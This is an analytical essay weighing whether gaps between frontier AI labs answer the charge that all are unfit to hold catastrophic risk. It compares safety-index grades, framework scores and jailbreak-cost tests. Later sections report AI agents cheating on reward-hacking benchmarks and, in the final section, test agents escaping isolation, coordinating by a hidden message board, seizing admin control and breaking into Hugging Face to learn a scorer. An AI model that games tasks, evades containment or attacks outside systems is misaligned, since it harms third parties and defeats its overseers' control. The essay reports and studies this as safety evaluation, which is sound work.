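# Do differences among frontier AI labs defeat the verdict that all of them are unfit to hold catastrophic risk?

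## What does it mean to call all frontier labs unfit, and which forms of the charge could differences answer?

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Several of their chief executives have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. Yet the companies largely decide for themselves which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. Some critics conclude that no private company should make these decisions. This is the blanket verdict that all frontier labs are unfit to hold catastrophic risk. Opponents reply that the labs differ a great deal and that each should be judged on its own record. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the critics are charging the labs with, which varies from critic to critic.

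### The companies and their promises

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021, as Dubach recounts in *Two Anthropics*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, it announced a "capped-profit" model a little over three years later so that it could spend more on computing power and staff. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is known in AI for its Llama models. Elon Musk's company xAI, which some 2026 sources call SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

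Some of these companies publish open-weight models. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. Once the weights are public, the maker can no longer enforce the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests, such as trained refusals and filters.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests new models against the threshold and lists the safeguards that any model that crosses it must have. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or hold back the release if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are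 ready. A competitor clause lets the company relax a safeguard or a pause because of what its rivals do.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, told a US Senate subcommittee that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were voluntary "if-then commitments" (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). Meta and xAI have since published frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute reviewers complained that these documents sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. At xAI they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the "then" part of the commitment is missing. The three Chinese developers have no published framework, and the reviewers urged Mistral to publish a full one.

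### What "unfit" means

A company is unfit to hold a catastrophic risk when outsiders cannot reasonably rely on it to keep the chance of catastrophe from its own systems at an acceptable level for as long as it makes the decisions. Such a company need not be malicious or incompetent. It may be unfit because the chance is too high now. Even if the chance is acceptable now, the company may be unfit because it would let the chance rise under pressure, or because nothing binds next year's management to this year's policy.

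Fitness also depends on the hazard. A company might handle today's models well enough and still be unfit to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with superintelligence. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build one without causing a catastrophe. They call the more cautious companies "still reckless" and say Anthropic is praised for restraint only because observers are "grading on a curve".

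Toner's criticism is milder. She told the senators that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", and that even companies trying hard to do the right thing have a strong incentive to move as fast as they can. But she wrote that launch dates determine how much safety work is done "in some companies", which allows that in others they may not. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to criticizing all the labs. He told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that companies have an incentive to rush out products before a competitor does, "even if they have the best intentions". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has testified about the risk of human extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes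 him as finding nothing in the statements of chief executives and other experts to suggest that this risk is close to acceptable.

These critics want different remedies. Toner asked for transparency rules, licensed auditors and whistleblower protection. Tegmark wants something like a drug regulator, so that companies would have to convince experts a model is safe before selling it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. So someone can call every lab unfit to hold catastrophic risk without wanting every lab to close, as Toner and Tegmark do when they object to companies making the decision alone.

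On the other side, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours answered "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000 Hours, 2024). It said such a job can be a good or a bad idea, depending on the role, the individual and the company. Its staff had revised the article because the previous year's events had made them more worried about this kind of work, but they still declined to give one answer for all labs. Anthropic's founding rationale rests on a similar premise. As Dubach describes it, powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so such labs have to stay there, and their competition on safety will then push rivals to improve in a "race to the top". If that is right, a careful lab should be compared with whoever would otherwise take its place.

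Neither argument quite answers the verdict. Advice about where to work compares the options open to one person, and a job at a lab can be worth taking because the lab is dangerous. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character, but a move like that doesn't show that Anthropic is fit. The founding rationale is also comparative. Anthropic could be better than whatever lab would take its place and still fall well below any acceptable standard.

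### Relative and absolute judgements

A lab can be judged relative to other labs, or absolutely, against a standard that stays fixed however the others do. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 60 and the pupils score 52, 41, 30 and 12. A parent choosing a study partner for a child should care about the large gap between first and last, but even the best pupil has failed.

Risk analysts make the same distinction. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on the companies' own frameworks, separates marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, from absolute risk, the total amount. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure, which helps explain why a company might prefer it. If the baseline is what rivals have already released, each lab in turn can truthfully report that its new model adds little danger, while the total risk stays far too high.

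An absolute scale still leaves open how high the standard should be. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade against absolute standards, and they failed only three of the nine companies outright. But the overall grade also covers transparency and present-day harms, so a pass does not show that a company can safely hold a risk to civilisation. On existential safety alone, no company got above a C-.

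Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Toner cites the figure, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who treat it as an admission that Anthropic is endangering billions of people. But the estimate covers how things go overall, with every developer included, so by itself it does not show how much of the danger comes from Anthropic. It does support the view that the present course is unacceptable, since any acceptable level of risk for the world would be far below 10 percent.

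### Four forms of the charge

The critics' arguments contain four charges, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Ranking the labs refutes none of them, and the reason differs for each charge.

The threshold charge is that every lab, judged individually, falls below an absolute standard. Miles Brundage made this charge in 2024, when he resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. Readiness here means roughly being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. Because the charge covers every lab, a single lab that met the standard would refute it. Ranking the labs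 would not, because a ranking doesn't show whether any of them meets the standard.

It is hard to establish that even one lab is fit. Toner testified that there were no scientifically grounded, agreed methods for assessing what risks a model poses, so the verdict depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. If a lab must demonstrate safety to outside experts, as under Tegmark's proposal, then a lab that cannot measure its risk has already failed. If the risk must instead be low in fact, poor measurement leaves the charge neither proven nor refuted. For irreversible harms, the first standard seems more reasonable, because otherwise we would learn the true level of risk from the accident. Brundage's statement also dates from 2024. A lab that was not ready then could become ready, so anyone pressing the threshold charge has to keep checking. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the check would have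 to be technical, because a sound method of building superintelligence safely would change their minds and better governance at one lab would not.

The incentive charge is that profit and rivalry make any private lab unreliable, whatever its character or current behavior. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Russell's belief that the head of each main AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would throw the executive out. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing that the incentives to put rapid deployment first "apply to the entire industry", as TechTarget reported. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former lab employees, six of them anonymous, argues that strong financial incentives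 lead AI companies to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. That claim covers labs with unusual governance structures as well as ordinary corporations. But the signatories also write, more cautiously, that they doubt the companies can "all" be trusted to share what they know about risks, which is compatible with trusting one or two. Saunders signed the letter and Russell endorsed it, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it independently.

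A top place in a ranking does not answer the incentive charge, because the leader may have earned it with safety work that required little sacrifice. Some safety work is even profitable. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that customers get upset when models are unreliable and that competition then pushes companies to fix the fault. Customers have much less reason to complain about catastrophic risk, since the harm would fall mostly on other people and the warning might come too late. It would count against the charge if a lab repeatedly gave up a launch, a market or a round of funding for the sake of safety while its rivals went ahead.

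Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have also replied by denying the conflict. Fortune (2026) reported in September their claim that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend, most of the time. If safety and capability rose together, rivalry would do less damage, and the incentive charge would weaken even if no lab showed restraint. But the same report notes that a lapse by a more powerful model can have worse consequences, so fewer but larger accidents may not mean less catastrophic risk. Meanwhile, the money at stake is growing. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI is preparing to list, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. Once a company is listed, its earlier record of restraint would be a weaker guide for outsiders to how it behaves.

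The weakest-link charge is about the labs as a group and need not be true of each one. The claim is that the least careful lab sets most of the total risk, so the charge would stand even if every other lab were impeccable. Wide differences between labs strengthen it, because for any given average, a wider spread usually means a more dangerous lab at the bottom. Open-weight release adds to the worry, since one developer can release a model that no one can then recall. Mistral disputes counting open release as an added risk. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that open models let businesses build in the controls they need, and that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. This is a reason to think the labs with the best grades could be dangerous in a different way, but released weights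 still cannot be recalled.

A defender could defeat the weakest-link charge by showing that the reckless labs are too far behind to cause a catastrophe. A careless company with weak models may not even count as a frontier lab. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that recklessness and incompetence go together. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system to which investigators and critics attribute two crashes that killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants. For AI, they cite a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a US Defense Department contract while a version of Grok was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. These examples show that a company can cut corners and remain competitive, but not how often that happens, and Volkswagen and Boeing were giants long before the misconduct.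 A defender could also argue that careful labs make careless ones less dangerous by building defences or setting standards that rivals copy. Another possible argument is that risk adds up across labs, so each careful lab reduces the total.

The last charge, the durability charge, is that a company's good record today does not bind it tomorrow. Rankings change. Between the Future of Life Institute's index of December 2025 and that of July 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Formal powers can also fail. On 17 November 2023, as Fan and Nguyen recount, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he later returned to power. Whether or not the board judged him fairly, it had the legal authority to remove him but could not make the removal last. Written promises have proved even easier to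 revise. The institute's 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors.

No institution can guarantee its own future conduct, and governments and regulators change hands too, so the durability charge is too strong if it requires such a guarantee from labs. It is more useful to ask what would have to happen before a lab could abandon a safeguard, and how soon outsiders would know. A lab's long record of keeping promises against its own interest would be some evidence against the charge. A mechanism outside management's control, such as a law or an auditor with the power to stop a release, would be stronger evidence. The reviewers' advice to individual companies suggests that such mechanisms are scarce even inside the better labs. They asked OpenAI to remove its leaders'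 ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. A lab that accepted an outside veto would have a good answer to the durability charge. It would also no longer hold the risk alone, which is most of what Toner and Tegmark are asking for.

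## How far apart are the labs when outsiders measure them?

Judging the labs one by one would be pointless if they were nearly alike. Some outsiders have measured the gaps between them by grading each company's policies and practices from what it publishes, while others have attacked the models and counted how often the safeguards fail.

### Grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American university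 scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
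| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences, so the scores are more informative. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI failed with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored between 2.0 and 2.7, Meta scored 1.32, and the other five all scored below 0.9. The highest and lowest scores are 2.33 points apart, which is over half of the 4.3-point scale.

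The labs' grades are lowest and closest together in existential safety, the domain most relevant to the blanket verdict. The reviewers looked at each company's strategy for very advanced AI, its internal monitoring and controls, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI share the highest grade, a D+, Google DeepMind has a D and the other six fail. (The index's text gives the highest grade as C-, but the grade table has no C- in that domain.) Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing. Sharing information helps outsiders notice problems, but it doesn't by itself make a company's level of risk acceptable.

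The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of the ten information-sharing indicators reflect its own activities. One is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. That gives some reason to distrust the grades, since a company could lose marks simply for disagreeing with the institute about policy. But it hardly affects the ranking. If we drop the whole information-sharing domain and average the other five letter grades, the only change is that Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai.

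The panel's makeup is a more serious problem for using the grades as absolute marks. The seven reviewers included Stuart Russell, whose view that lab leaders cannot disarm alone is part of the incentive charge; David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given every lab better marks for existential safety. But uniform severity would not explain why xAI is two points below Anthropic. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven disagreed. With so few reviewers, it would be unwise to make much of the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

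The five companies that answered the questionnaire, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five. It covers practices that are hard to see from outside, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models, so reviewers have less to credit when a company doesn't answer. Perhaps companies with little to report also have less reason to answer. Tegmark told the news agency AFP that the institute had approached Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. The objection has some merit, since a company cannot monitor how people use its models on their own machines. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored higher, and a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

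SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, which safeguards it promises, and who inside the company is responsible for decisions and oversight. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

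Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the highest score any company reached on each criterion would score 54%.

The median company could triple its score by adopting the best parts of all twelve frameworks, but that would still bring it only to 54%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and draws on industries with decades of experience of accidents, so low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. What score should count as a pass is a separate question. But some of the gaps bear directly on catastrophic risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of danger not already on its list.

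The companies differ far more on governance, where Anthropic scored 49% and Google DeepMind 12%. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score for such a post was zero. These differences result from how each company has chosen to organise itself, so closing them doesn't require solving any open technical problem.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that grading a document differs from grading conduct. A careful company that writes little could score below a careless one that writes a lot. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published a month after Grok 4, left them out. Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. Even a company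 that keeps its promises may have made poor ones, because companies earn credit for having a threshold whether or not they set it at the right level. The institute's index partly addresses this objection, because its risk assessment domain covers the tests that companies have actually run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all get a C+ in that domain.

SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Leaving G42 out would not change the order of the others, but its score may show that a company can do well by writing its framework with the scoring criteria in mind. SaferAI does publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so readers can check each one, which they cannot do with the index's confidential grades.

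Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, before the February 2026 rewrite weakened its pause commitment. The institute's reviewers graded Anthropic after the rewrite and asked it to reverse the change, but they still gave it the best mark for safety frameworks. The two gradings of frameworks agree almost completely, with Anthropic and OpenAI in front, Google DeepMind and Meta close together, and xAI behind. They are not fully independent, though, since the institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions.

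The measured gap between Meta and Google DeepMind depends on what a scorecard covers. Stelling and colleagues score the two companies level, but they report that AI Lab Watch, which covers many kinds of safety practice, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. By their account, Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes more detailed commitments to monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. But AI Lab Watch and the institute also consider safety research and model documentation, where Google DeepMind has more to show. So Meta does about as well as Google DeepMind in writing down what it will do and worse in most other respects.

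### Tests of the models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of defeating the safeguards on one flagship model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers ran the same attacks on each model under the same conditions, seeking help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of these areas. They then calculated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend, on average, to find a universal attack.

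Of 1,000 attacks that the tools assembled at random, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each universal attack cost about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When experts steered the search, the counts rose to 385 and 231. Neither method produced a universal attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

For those two models, FAR.AI could calculate only a minimum cost, of more than $14,000, because its search found nothing. If 1,000 attempts find nothing, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised the minimum. The gap between Grok and the two strongest models is therefore at least 240-fold and may be far larger, and we can't tell from the test which of those two is better protected. The dollar amounts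 are not market prices, since they assume FAR.AI's own tools. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

Earlier models suggest that the gap is between the companies, not just between these four models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had also withstood every attack. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in one area but about as badly or worse in the rest. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and every weakness the testers found has a known defence. If so, the gap comes mostly from how much each company has chosen to spend on a problem that others have largely dealt with. That counts against xAI and Google more than a failure at an unsolved problem would.

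The two strong results also need qualifying, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the network company Cisco tried a version of these attacks on 15 closed models from five companies. Its researchers first made single requests, then held conversations in which the attacker kept trying after a refusal. Single requests got past the Claude models a few percent of the time, while persistent attacks succeeded 11 to 16 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25, and for Gemini 3 Pro from about 18 to 73. Under persistent attack, Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, at 88 percent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did best, at about 8 percent, although Nova did relatively badly on single requests.

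These models were older than the ones FAR.AI tested, and the requests were different, so the percentages can't be compared directly. But the order at the top depended on the method of attack, with Anthropic ahead on one test and Amazon on the other. Amazon's safety framework had earned only the median score from SaferAI, 18%. Grok was at the bottom and Gemini did badly with either team's methods.

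A model can also do well on tests of this kind by refusing nearly everything. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this in the safety index it launched in December. The score, described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. The company tests closed models as their makers serve them, filters included. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, as a motivated attacker would. Testing without filters is a fair measure of what a determined person can get out of a model. It is a harsher measure of how careful the developer was, because any filters the developer runs on its own service earn no credit.

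Refusing dangerous requests is only part of safety, because companies now sell models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The security company Gray Swan tests such agents. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats, for instance by getting a high score without doing the task. Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Another benchmark measures indirect prompt injection, an attack in which, according to the US standards agency NIST, someone tries to hijack an agent by planting malicious instructions in material it will process, such as an email or a website.

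OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google did worst on cheating but best on prompt injection, where attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, stresses that open-weight models fared worst. That fits the prompt injection results better than the cheating results, where a closed Google model did worst.

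A second test of cheating ranks a different lab first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark called CheatBench after its researchers noticed agents faking their work on freelance tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek are at 75% and Grok is at 78%. Since Muse Spark has the second-lowest rate, any OpenAI model on the list must have cheated at least 39% of the time, though the best of them hardly cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios. Differences in tasks and model versions may explain OpenAI's worse result, but a buyer or regulator who relied on either benchmark alone would still be too confident in the lab it ranked first.

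FAR.AI and Gray Swan both also work for developers, which gives them a reason to judge those developers leniently. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a prompt injection competition that Gray Swan designed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. The results show little sign of favouritism, since attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the competition. Nvidia helped Gray Swan introduce 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, yet Nvidia's model had the worst prompt injection result that Fakti.bg lists.

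A subtler bias seems more likely, because a lab that works closely with testers learns what they look for and can fix those faults first. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do well in most of these tests, are among Gray Swan's collaborators. Some of their fixes will make their models safer, though others may only improve their test scores. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which limits the problem but makes the results harder for anyone else to check.

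### Differences within one lab

All these tests measure models, while the blanket verdict is about companies. Extending a model's result to its company is hard because some models from the same company behave very differently. In Gray Swan's reward hacking test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Neon is about 7 percentage points from OpenAI's best model and nearly 55 from Flash, so on this test the choice of Google model matters more than the choice between Google and OpenAI.

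Not every lab's models differ this much. In Gray Swan's results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, so the choice between them matters little on this test.

Even a single model's test results can vary with its settings. Help Net Security reports that the success rate of persistent attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast fell by more than 40 points when Cisco's researchers turned on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying. The mode is off by default, and the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that mentioned such a difference.

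Results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, and by November Google had released several Gemini 4 models. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates are 6.2% and 2.9%. Google is still behind, but by a factor of two to four, whereas FAR.AI found a factor of at least 50. The two organisations measure different things, so this does not prove that Google narrowed the gap, but the July gap should not be treated as a lasting property of the company.

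If a company's models vary this much, someone has to decide which one to judge it by. An average would be misleading, because an attacker does not choose a model at random. For misuse, the model that matters is the least protected one that can do serious harm. For loss of control, it is probably the most capable one, wherever the company runs it. By either standard, several good models do not make up for one badly protected one, and Google looks worse than its best results suggest.

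### Do the measures agree?

Four labs appear in both gradings and in the tests by FAR.AI and Gray Swan.

| Lab | Future of Life Institute score | SaferAI framework score | FAR.AI cost to defeat safeguards | Gray Swan reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | over $14,000 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | over $14,000 | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | $278 | 8.0% to 62.8% |
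| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | $58 | 50.9% |

The measures agree more than the objections to each would suggest. Both gradings put the labs in the same order, and FAR.AI's costs fit that order, with a tie at the top. With only four labs this is modest evidence, since a random order would fit as well one time in twelve. But the match extends beyond the totals to SaferAI's risk treatment dimension, which covers the safeguards a company promises. There Anthropic has 41%, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%. Those scores come from documents alone, and Timm and colleagues found much the same pattern when they attacked the models much later. So a company's documents seem to be some evidence of what it does.

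xAI's position is the firmest result. It has a failing grade from the institute and the cheapest safeguards to defeat, did worst in Cisco's test and has the highest cheating rate that IT Brew reports. In Gray Swan's test it is ahead only of one Google model among the results that Fakti.bg names. These measurements come from organisations with different methods and different interests, and no plausible bias explains all of them. Anthropic is first or close to first nearly everywhere, though often by a margin that a change of test could reverse.

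Google DeepMind is hard to classify. The institute's reviewers place it just behind OpenAI, with the same C+ for risk assessment, but its July flagship was in the same tier as Grok when FAR.AI attacked it. A company can evidently run respectable evaluations, publish a good deal of safety research and still release a model that is cheap to turn to harmful ends. Anyone who uses policy grades to argue for exceptions to the blanket verdict would have to include Google DeepMind and explain why attacking its model cost only $278.

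None of these numbers measures the probability of catastrophe, and the ratios between them mean little. Safeguards that cost 240 times as much to defeat do not make a lab 240 times safer. A cost of $14,000 may stop a lone attacker but would hardly deter a government. How much a cheap attack matters also depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail. The reward hacking tests are only indirect evidence about loss of control, because they measure cheating on ordinary, low-stakes tasks.

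Most of the tests also begin only after a model is on sale. Before that, when outsiders rarely see it, a company may use its most capable system internally for research and for writing its own code. The Future of Life Institute reviewers asked OpenAI, which they ranked second, to evaluate the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread.

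## What do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about each lab?

In the summer of 2026, several labs admitted that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. These admissions show how labs handle models before release. Most of the agents were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Labs turn off some safeguards for these exercises to learn what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. The tests are therefore safe only if the agent cannot reach computers outside the exercise.

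### OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

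Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the right answer, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while a few refused to take part.

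Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led to an investigation. OpenAI's staff found the connection the next day and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. Disclosing it within a day was fast, but OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long because, according to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

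OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings was much worse. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to a cyber test and noticed the message board again, but on-call staff said the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They repaired the service and let cyber tests resume on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. People at OpenAI had already seen the danger twice, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response, who decided whether testing should continue, did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

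OpenAI also had automatic monitors that might have prevented the break-in. It already used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI has since required such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, since staff no longer need to be sure that something is wrong before they stop a test. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some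 training.

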